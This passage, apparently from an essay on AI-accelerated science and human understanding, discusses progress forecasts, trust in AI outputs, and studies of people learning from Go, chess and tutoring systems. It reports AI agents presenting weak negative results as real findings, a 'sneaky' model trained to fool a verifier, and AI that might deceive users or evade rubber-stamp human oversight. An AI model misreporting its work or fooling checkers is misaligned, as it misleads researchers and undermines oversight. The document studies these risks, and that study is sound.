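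These gaps may overstate what AI could achieve, because the best workers may owe their lead to dexterity or years of practice, which instructions can't pass on in an afternoon. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note and say they are uncertain about the size of the gains. They are also estimating the output of the whole economy, and research would gain less, because doubling the number of technicians lets a laboratory run more experiments at once but doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner. Excluding the gains from extra workers, hands-on work would become at most 6 times faster. In the biomedical project that Hebenstreit and colleagues modelled, laboratory work takes 12 months, of which 3 are biological waiting time. Doing the other 9 months of work 6 times faster would reduce the total to 4.5 months, making the laboratory work about 2.7 times faster overall.

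Real-time advice could still help researchers learn hands-on skills that written instructions can't teach. The laboratories that copied the TEA laser needed contact with people who had already built one. An AI system that watched a beginner's hands could point out mistakes as an experienced colleague would, if it had learned the skill itself, perhaps from recordings of experts. The closest test so far is a trial of AI help for laboratory novices, who have far more to gain from advice than skilled researchers do.

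Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that laboratories at both institutions are already using Claude agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can make a research project take years. The people quoted work for Anthropic or the Allen Institute, and none of them gives a measured speed-up.

### Whether researchers can trust the help

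All of this saves time only if researchers can rely on it. They never see what a filter rejected, and an explanation may convince them of something false. DeBardeleben points out that a fluent explanation can string together many true statements and still reach a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Kim and her colleagues concede that their own proposal gives up some completeness in exchange for conversation, which makes it poorly suited to high-stakes situations where the model might be deceiving its user.

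Errors in the explanations can cancel out the time they save. In the example, the researcher gets 8 good findings in 55 days with both the filter and the explanations. If two of the eight explanations mislead the researcher, and each mistake takes 20 days to find and fix, the total rises to 95 days. The gain then falls from 2.9 to 1.7, the same as with the filter alone.

One reply is that people can trust a system on its track record, as they trust a weather forecast without following the calculation. They could build the record by checking a sample of what the filter rejects, but this would take a lot of time. Two of the 85 rejected candidates are good, so a researcher who checked 25 at random would have only about an even chance of finding a good one. Those checks would take 25 days, more than the 15 spent on everything the filter passed. A whole research community could share the work,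 since many people can use the same record.

A track record also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. DeBardeleben notes that success at searching the literature is weak evidence of how well a system estimates uncertainty. And a long run of correct answers can make people careless. In a report on Anthropic's staff study, the business news site Inc. Russia quotes a Drexel University professor who warns that when AI works reliably for months, its users learn that checking rarely changes anything, and then they miss the error when it comes.

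Independent checks are a better basis for trust where they exist. Mathematicians have formal proof, programmers have tests for some kinds of code, and anyone can recompute a claimed record in the degree–diameter problem. A chemist can make a predicted material and measure it. Agreement from a second AI model is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Randomised trials are an excellent independent check in medicine, but they can take years, so they do little to save researchers' time.

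Explanations are harder to check than results. Lean can confirm a theorem even when the accompanying explanation is misleading, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code showed. A reader can test an explanation by using it to predict a new case or prove a variation of the theorem, then checking the answer independently. There is no comparable test for a filter's judgement of which findings are important, and researchers may have to wait years to see which ones other people use.

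## The view that research will proceed without human understanding

An AI system can use another system's result without waiting for a person to understand it. If AI systems come to do most research, check each other's work and build on whatever passes, the time people take to understand findings will no longer delay the next one. People would set the goals and receive the products, such as a drug, an alloy or a better AI model. They might learn why the products work only later, or never.

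People who hold this view can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that humans are slow to understand new findings. They see this as a reason to stop making research wait until humans understand them.

### Research that feeds itself

Some computer searches already proceed without human understanding at each step. DeBardeleben describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the scores guide the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. Nobody had to understand one candidate program before the system moved on to the next. But people had to supply the problem and the test, and most scientific questions have no test that a computer can run by itself.

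*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) proposes something similar for experiments. Automated laboratories would share computer-readable records of everything they tried, including the failures that rarely reach a published paper. Once a record passed its quality checks, AI systems at other laboratories could use it to plan their next experiments without waiting for anyone to write it up. The network does not exist yet, but some evidence suggests that such records are useful. Researchers trained a model on past attempts, including failed ones, to make materials in hot, pressurised water. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose.

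The case for this view is strongest when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Suppose an AI system produces a better one in 8 weeks, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. Four rounds take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 weeks. If people spend 4 weeks understanding each result before work continues, the four rounds take 31 weeks, and the AI is working for only one of the last five. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this kind of delay in its model, where the speed of the feedback depends partly on how long an improvement takes to increase research capability. A company that dropped the human step would finish in about half the time, which would put pressure on its competitors to drop it too.

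### The progress multiplier in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with an AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run.

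The multiplier is a relative speed, so a high value does not mean that progress continues forever. If human researchers would take 5 to 10 years to run out of improvements, a company with a multiplier of 100 would run out in 18 to 37 days.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the multiplier at four stages. It assumes that the first stage arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no extra computing power for training.

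| Stage | Multiplier | Time to the next stage with human researchers only | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

At the first stage, leading scientists still decide what to try, and large teams of AI agents write the code about 100 times faster than before. The multiplier is only 5 because the scientists still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to do next. At the second stage, AI systems take over the scientists' work as well, and "all the labor is automated".

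Kokotajlo and Lifland get from 5 to 25 by first imagining every researcher sped up 30 times. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which they estimate cuts the gain to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then roughly halve the total because copies of one AI system would share blind spots, which gives 26. Several of these inputs are guesses or come from informal polls, one of which had six respondents. Another of their methods gave 417, which they set aside as too high.

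The human-only times in the table add up to 118 years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, points out that the assumed multipliers reduce this to about a year. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the value for research that people still lead, the work would take about 24 years. The forecast of a one-year transition therefore depends on people giving up the lead early. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a note that their forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement and is very uncertain.

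Amdahl's law seems to rule out such large multipliers if any step stays slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better judgement can reduce the number of steps. Suppose a discovery takes ten experiments, each needing five weeks to choose and five weeks to carry out, or 100 weeks in all. Choosing instantly cuts this to 50 weeks. If an AI system also chooses well enough that two experiments are sufficient, the discovery takes ten weeks, even though each experiment still takes five weeks to carry out.

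This is a good reply, but it also supports the case for keeping humans involved, because two results take less time to understand than ten. It holds only if experiments could be chosen much better than they are now, and AI researchers disagree about how much better.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used the answers as one of their inputs. The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee joined their company, all as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. The company could do 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

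The table converts their answers, which they mostly gave in months or years, into speed-up factors.

| Researcher | A project they had worked on | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 |

So 900 times as much thinking would make progress perhaps 2 to 20 times faster. Most of the five attributed the gap to limited computing power, since new algorithms need large experiments that take time to run. One said experiments already had to wait for computers. Another pointed to fields such as robotics and protein folding, where AI systems need data from the physical world. They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought competent researchers already choose almost as well as possible, while another thought a few experiments provide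 most of the value and AI could find more of them.

None of the researchers interviewed could name human understanding as the bottleneck, because the scenario assumed that the whole company was already automated. The interviews are therefore evidence about how fast research might go without people, but not about whether people can be left out. One researcher worried that the AI copies would have to spend time reviewing each other's code, as happens when a company hires more engineers. AI systems that build on each other's findings also have to absorb them, even if they do it much faster than people.

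Five people are a very small sample. The interviewers found them through their own contacts and think the five best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much of the coding at these companies.

### Experiments become the scarce resource

Outside AI research, removing people from the loop would leave other delays. DeBardeleben expects a "scarcity inversion", in which machine reasoning becomes plentiful and research instead waits for a choice of which questions to pursue, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and an institution that can take responsibility for acting on it.

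DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that capable AI agents would also make choosing and checking easier, since both involve reasoning. But reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Particle accelerators have limited hours, telescopes have fixed schedules, and a sample may need preparation and a safety review before an instrument can run. Even with advanced AI, the biomedical project that Hebenstreit and colleagues modelled would spend most of its time waiting for biological processes.

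Skipping the measurements would be risky. Ding gives an example from protein design, where researchers use one AI system to predict whether another system's designs will fold and bind. The designs can become fitted to the predictor's biases and then fail in the laboratory, and one study found that many designs that passed such a screen were false positives. AI systems that check only each other could build a long series of results on a shared mistake.

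DeBardeleben's argument therefore supports part of this view. It explains why human reading speed might stop mattering in materials science or biology, but progress in those fields would still be much slower than AI reasoning. Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology relies on similar limits.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

None of this will happen soon if AI systems cannot do research worth building on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the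 agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with less than half of the model budget spent.

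The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So AI checking worked fairly well in this case, and the agents failed because they didn't change course in response. Other AI systems could at least have used the reviews to avoid building on these papers.

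The evaluation has weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written text and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are also known for arguing that AI will not speed up science quickly. But when the team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all of the same failures appeared.

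People who expect automated research have two replies. The first is that the graders were looking for a paper that people would want to read, and AI systems don't need well-written papers. That is a reason to discount the low marks for clarity, but not the poor datasets or the conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The second, more convincing reply is that models improve quickly. The test measured what two models could do in mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer ones. If later agents pass, this objection to automated research largely disappears.

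### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even good automated research might not accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model it happens when

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the pace of improvement changes when a company's existing algorithms get 1% better. In most industries it is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. The other two terms describe the feedback through AI. Making the algorithms 1% better raises the AI's capabilities by c%, and making the AI 1% more capable raises the pace of improvement by b%. If a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.5, the total, a + bc, is 0.9, so each round of progress adds proportionally less than the last.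 If b rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself.

Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining progress would require it to become 4 times as productive.

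The estimate depends on how much faster AI engineers are reported to work, and Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. They also think this speedup has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Human involvement affects b. If AI agents can do only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack judgement about what to try, then each improvement in the agents adds less while people do the rest. Requiring people to understand each result would have a similar effect. But limited computing power and data can also lower b or c, so a company that removed every person from its research might still fall short of the threshold.

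Supporters of the automated view can fairly reply that research does not need to be self-sustaining to move beyond what people understand. AI companies keep buying more computers, and better AI earns them the money to buy still more. AI systems could therefore do most of the research at a steady pace, with nobody understanding the results. The objection weakens the claim that research will accelerate explosively much more than the claim that it will be automated.

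Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will improve quickly at work that is easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding, and more slowly at other work. Human understanding might then stop limiting the pace of research in easily verified fields but still limit it in others.

### Whether science should go on without understanding

Heidari and Mohseni object even to automated research that works perfectly. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. People should still lead, they argue, because one of the essential aims of science is human understanding that a community shares and passes on to new researchers. They propose a two-part test for handing a task to AI:

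- **Human understanding:** the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without depending on the AI, and will keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** people who can be held accountable decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

The test measures what people can answer for, regardless of who did the drafting. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the test's wording, which she adopted with minor changes.

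If people only set goals, the first part would not be met, and only half of the second would be. Heidari and Mohseni want the public and its institutions to control the goals and uses of research, and researchers to control its hypotheses, methods and interpretations. A government that asks for a cure and is given a drug has exercised only the first kind of control.

Their practical argument is that an AI system that has been accurate so far may fail in a new field or pursue aims that people don't share, and people can't rule this out if every check comes from similar systems. DeBardeleben sees a related problem with human supervisors, who may routinely approve thousands of fast decisions because they have no time to examine them, and approval without understanding provides little protection.

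Heidari and Mohseni would allow findings that nobody understands, but they want scientists to record whether each finding is merely verified or also understood. Under their rules, researchers who publish an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain it, and those who later rely on a result that nobody can explain would disclose this. Funders and universities would pay for and reward the work of explaining such results, starting with those that many others depend on or whose failure would do the most damage. Meanwhile, doctors could prescribe a drug that had passed its trials even if nobody could explain how it works.

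They also concede that in an emergency, when a faster answer could save many lives, researchers may hand the whole investigation to AI and leave understanding for later. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, the researchers must disclose what they skipped, and the results must get priority for later study. People keep control over the direction of the research throughout.

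One reply is that a rule that slows ordinary research also leads to deaths outside emergencies, because it delays cures for many diseases that kill people every year. Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining treatments that already work takes money away from finding new ones. They think understanding is worth that price, though patients might disagree.

Another reply is that an argument about what science should do is not a forecast. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists' norms do not bind the companies building AI systems in the same way they bind universities. If those companies gain a large advantage from research that nobody understands, a labelling rule at academic journals is unlikely to stop them. Governments or customers could insist on explanations, especially after a serious failure, so the outcome depends partly on politics.

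### Where the three views part

The first disagreement is about how fast people can learn what AI has found. If a good explanation lets a competent researcher grasp a new idea in days, there is little to gain from leaving people out of the research. If understanding the idea takes years, researchers will either wait, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or go ahead without understanding it.

It is also unclear whether checking can keep up with the volume of findings. AI systems can build on each other's work only if they catch most errors before the next system relies on that work. Human researchers who use AI also need most errors caught before they rely on its findings.

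It is also unclear how much speeding up single tasks shortens whole projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that making coding 100 times faster would make AI research only 5 times faster while people lead it, and the gain could be smaller in fields with more laboratory work. If large gains on single tasks already shorten whole projects, AI assistance may be enough. Otherwise, the need for human understanding is only one possible cause of the remaining delays.

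How much keeping researchers involved slows the work depends partly on whether understanding results takes longer than running physical tests. Mathematicians have no experiments to wait for, so time spent understanding one result can directly delay the next. In a laboratory where cells take three months to grow, researchers could study the last result while they wait for the next one, so keeping them involved might add almost no delay.

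## How quickly people learn what machines have discovered

Some of the best evidence on how fast experts learn from a superhuman machine comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. In a match that ended on 15 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol using tactics that other professionals found strange and then began to study. Databases record decades of professional games move by move, so researchers can check whether people played better afterwards.

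Better play doesn't by itself prove that players understand what the machine found. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter test: people taught by an AI system should be able to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. A player passes this test by improving in positions the machine never showed them, but not by copying its moves.

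### Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge each one. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position, and the team compared the chances of winning after the two moves:

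decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the decision scores 97%.

Scores barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory. They rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other superhuman programs appeared.

Players also became more original. At some point in a game, one move produces a sequence that no earlier game in the database contains. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, because familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. These gains are small for a single move, but they accumulate over the roughly 30 moves that each player makes in the 60 opening moves the team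 examined.

Professionals could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at moves where memory would help less. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these also improved, as did moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

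These tests make it unlikely that simple copying explains everything, but they don't rule out a subtler kind of copying. Much of the early game takes place in the corners, and a player who has memorised a good corner sequence can use it in a whole-board position that has never occurred before.

Corner sequences did change quickly. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked the first eight alternating moves in each corner across nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. The sequence that became most popular after strong programs arrived had hardly been played before, and it soon made up 18.7% of all sequences played. The combined share of the four most popular sequences had stayed between 8% and 13% for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%. Players' corner moves became more alike, even as their games as a whole departed from earlier games sooner.

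The strongest players changed most. In 2021 the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8% of play by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of play by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs rated moves without explaining them, so a player needed a lot of existing knowledge to see the point of a move and know how to follow it up. This is an example of Cohen and Levinthal's absorptive capacity. Choi and colleagues also point out that top players had previously had nobody better to learn from, which could explain the pattern just as well.

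In the earlier case of chess, by contrast, training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, according to a study by Gaessler and Piezunka cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). But a chess computer mainly gave players an opponent to practise against, while the Go programs offered new ideas that somebody had to interpret. Machine-generated findings in science are more like the Go case, so the specialists closest to an unexplained finding would probably absorb it first.

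### Seeing a move and being able to question it

Korean Go professionals improved little after AlphaGo's victory but markedly after Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, was released on 25 October 2017. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared 1.3 million of their moves, played from January 2014 to March 2020, with Leela Zero's choices. On average, the professionals' moves gave up 3.52 percentage points of winning chance relative to the program's. After the release, this gap narrowed mainly in each player's first 50 moves.

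Those two dates are 589 days apart, or a little over 19 months. Players therefore spent most of the lag waiting for a tool, and their moves improved measurably within months of getting it. The wait may have been shorter, since Choi and colleagues count an earlier program, Leela, as the first strong one released to the public. It came out in February 2017, only 11 months after the match.

AlphaGo's games showed players only its moves. Players discussed the reasons for those moves but could only guess at them. According to Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, the open programs also showed which moves they had considered, the chance of winning after each one, and the predicted continuation of the game. Players could try a move of their own and see the program's reply.

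Players doing compulsory military service in South Korea formed a comparison group. They had little access to the programs, and their moves showed almost no improvement over the same period. This supports the idea that the programs caused the gains, but these players also competed at most once a month and had little time to practise, and they might have fallen behind for those reasons alone.

Players gained much more from having Leela Zero than from studying the AlphaGo games that DeepMind released. With Leela Zero, they could see the program's evaluations and generate as many examples as they liked, in whatever positions they found confusing. The data are not enough to separate the effects of these two advantages.

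If research works the same way, people will absorb a machine-generated finding faster when they can question the system that produced it. A company that published its results but kept the system private would slow its readers down. However, a mathematician with a new proof starts with more than a Go player had in 2016, because a proof includes the reasoning behind its result and a game record lists only the moves.

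Players with access to a Go program may still find it a poor teacher. A commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* complains that Leela Zero and similar programs can't discuss a game as a person would, and that their great strength makes them worse partners for reviewing it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that, ten years after the match, professionals train with programs every day and tend to copy the suggested moves instead of developing their own style. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, makes the same choice as the AI more than 37% of the time, though that figure doesn't measure how often he could explain the choice.

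### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves which of the machine's ideas were new. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and the program looks ahead along many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along the continuation it preferred with the numbers along those it rejected. They searched for a vector v, made up mostly of zeros, that satisfied

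v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z is the list of numbers for a position. A vector of this kind picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred plans contain more of, and the team treated it as a concept. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

They then applied two filters. A concept had to carry information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and it had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept got better at the relevant positions after seeing examples. One surviving concept involves moving pieces across the whole board. In the example position, most players would press their attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage.

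Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took the human test. Each player first attempted four puzzles per concept, on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and the continuations it had calculated, before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues published the scores as percentages, so the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles per concept.

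| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, a large improvement from so few examples, but the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from practice or an easier second set. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the later journal version, is more cautious and says only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

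An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would play. The grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had noticed. But none of the three stages tested whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas later or used them in real games.

The grandmasters did not learn every concept. On one, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. On another, which involved playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching and missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that people need more examples to learn this concept, because they give more weight than AlphaZero does to things like getting the king to safety early.

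The experiment suggests that people can learn some superhuman ideas quickly. It doesn't show how many, because the team first discarded the concepts that an AI pupil could not learn, then taught the rest to some of the best players in the world.

### What makes a machine's discovery last

A community has to go on teaching a finding to newcomers, or it loses the finding when the first people who understood it leave. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied this with 1,155 people whom they recruited online. Each person chose ten moves through a small network of linked points, and each link gained or lost them some score. Taking the safe links, worth 200 points each, gave at most 2,000. A better plan accepted three losses of 50 in order to reach links worth 400:

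3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People tend to avoid early losses, so the team expected few to find this plan. A simple learning program found it after about five minutes of training.

The team set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated each solution and then tried the network alone. Nobody told them which players were machines. They then had to solve new networks, so memorising the old solutions was not enough.

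Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the better plan, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine. The plan survived through every generation in nine of the 15 mixed populations and died out in the other six. In each later generation of the mixed populations, 30% to 50% of people could state the plan in writing, although the next generation never saw what they wrote. Half the participants finished the session in under 14 minutes.

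The advantage shrank as people passed the plan on. People who could learn directly from the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human populations, while the last generation scored about 229 more. Both estimates are imprecise, but one would expect a decline if a few people failed to learn the plan each time.

These people learned from a machine's moves alone, which Go professionals had mostly failed to do with AlphaGo. They probably succeeded because their task was much easier. The better plan fits in one sentence, and learners could immediately compare their results with the demonstrator's.

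Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to permanently change how people solve a problem. People must be unlikely to make the discovery themselves, since otherwise the machine adds little. They must be able to learn it and pass it on. They must be able to see that it works better than their current approach, or they will have no reason to adopt it.

The team's pilot experiments show how easily the first two conditions can fail. People found simple strategies without help, and could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. In a computer simulation that tested the third condition, adding machines no longer helped when the simulated learners copied a random player instead of the highest scorer.

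AlphaFold predicts protein structures at a superhuman level. Brinkmann and colleagues nevertheless class its discoveries as unlearnable for now, because biologists have not gained new intuitions about protein folding from it the way Go players did about Go from AlphaGo. Researchers can use AlphaFold's predictions, but they still need AlphaFold to make new ones.

Research findings may often fail to meet the third condition too. The participants could see at once who had the higher score, whereas scientists may need years to find out which of two theories is more useful.

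Not everyone in a community has to learn a finding for it to last. Suppose one learner in ten picks up a difficult idea, and every learner can find somebody to teach it as long as anyone still knows it. With eight learners in each generation, the chance that at least one picks it up is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

so the chance that the idea survives four generations in a row is only about 11%. With 80 learners in each generation, it is about 99.9%. A large field can keep an idea that most of its members never master. A speciality with eight active researchers could easily lose it, and many machine-generated findings will fall in specialities of about that size.

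### Whether explanations from AI speed up learning

People in these studies learned from the machines' examples. Language models can also explain things in words, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that game-playing models can now justify their moves in English, which might help people learn faster. But most of the evidence so far comes from teaching people what other people already know.

Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard obtained one of the most favourable results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), they report a randomised trial with 194 physics students. An AI tutor covered the same material as an active-learning class, in which students work through problems with classmates and get feedback from the lecturer. Students learned more with the AI tutor, and in less time. In a 2026 conference talk, Miller and Kestin put the gain at close to one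 standard deviation. A full standard deviation would put the average tutored student ahead of about 84% of students taught in the active-learning class.

The tutor's design probably mattered a great deal. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the team instructed it to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class, so the students got an expert's explanations at their own pace. No such notes exist for a new machine-generated finding, so the AI system would have to work out a good explanation by itself.

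People learn less when AI does the work for them. Yao summarises a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who had AI help scored lower on average in a quiz afterwards. Among them, those who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or fix their code scored far lower. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

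Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned secondary-school mathematics students different kinds of help. A standard ChatGPT interface raised their grades in practice sessions by 48% but lowered their grades in later exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly finds that, across many such experiments, people perform better while they have the AI, but their ability to work without it afterwards stays flat or falls, depending largely on how the help works.

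Experts may be better than beginners at learning from AI. Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI tool for three months, then set them a task without it. Only the senior lawyers did better than a comparison group that had never had the tool. The junior lawyers' results were more often either good or poor, which suggests some of them learned from the tool while others relied on it instead of learning.

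Yao's own study had similar results. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved slightly less. He found no clear loss among users who had qualified for elite contests that prohibit AI. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to have higher team scores, although this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Yao could not observe AI use directly, so some of the signs may have come from people simply getting better at programming.

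Working scientists are more like the senior lawyers and elite programmers than like school students. That is some reason to expect AI explanations to help them, provided they still do enough of the thinking themselves. A researcher under pressure to absorb twenty findings a month would be tempted to skip that thinking.

Developers can also train an AI system to make its reasoning more legible, meaning easier for a reader to follow and check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong "helpful" model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and trained the verifier to catch them. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful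 model's solutions.

But those people also got worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. A system can write in a style that makes good arguments easier to check while including errors that are harder to find, so legibility is useful only if readers have some other reason to trust the system. The study measured how well people judged whether a solution was correct, not how much mathematics they learned from it.

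### From games and lessons to research

People can clearly learn at least some of what superhuman machines discover. Go professionals improved within months once they had a program they could question, and the grandmasters seem to have picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas from about a dozen examples. If research findings were as easy to learn, people would understand them much sooner than the first of the three views assumes. But there are several reasons to think many findings will be harder to learn.

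Feedback is much faster in games than in biology. A Go program can show a player what is wrong with a move almost at once, while a biologist who has misunderstood a machine's hypothesis may find out only when an experiment fails months later. Mathematics is closer to Go, because the proof assistant Lean can quickly check whether a reader's own variation on a proof works.

Game players also get far more use out of what they learn. A professional who masters a new corner sequence can play it in game after game, which makes the effort worthwhile and provides constant practice. Many theorems and materials will matter to only a few people, who may need each one once. Go players also win more games when they understand the machine better, while Thurston's readers gained little credit for understanding him.

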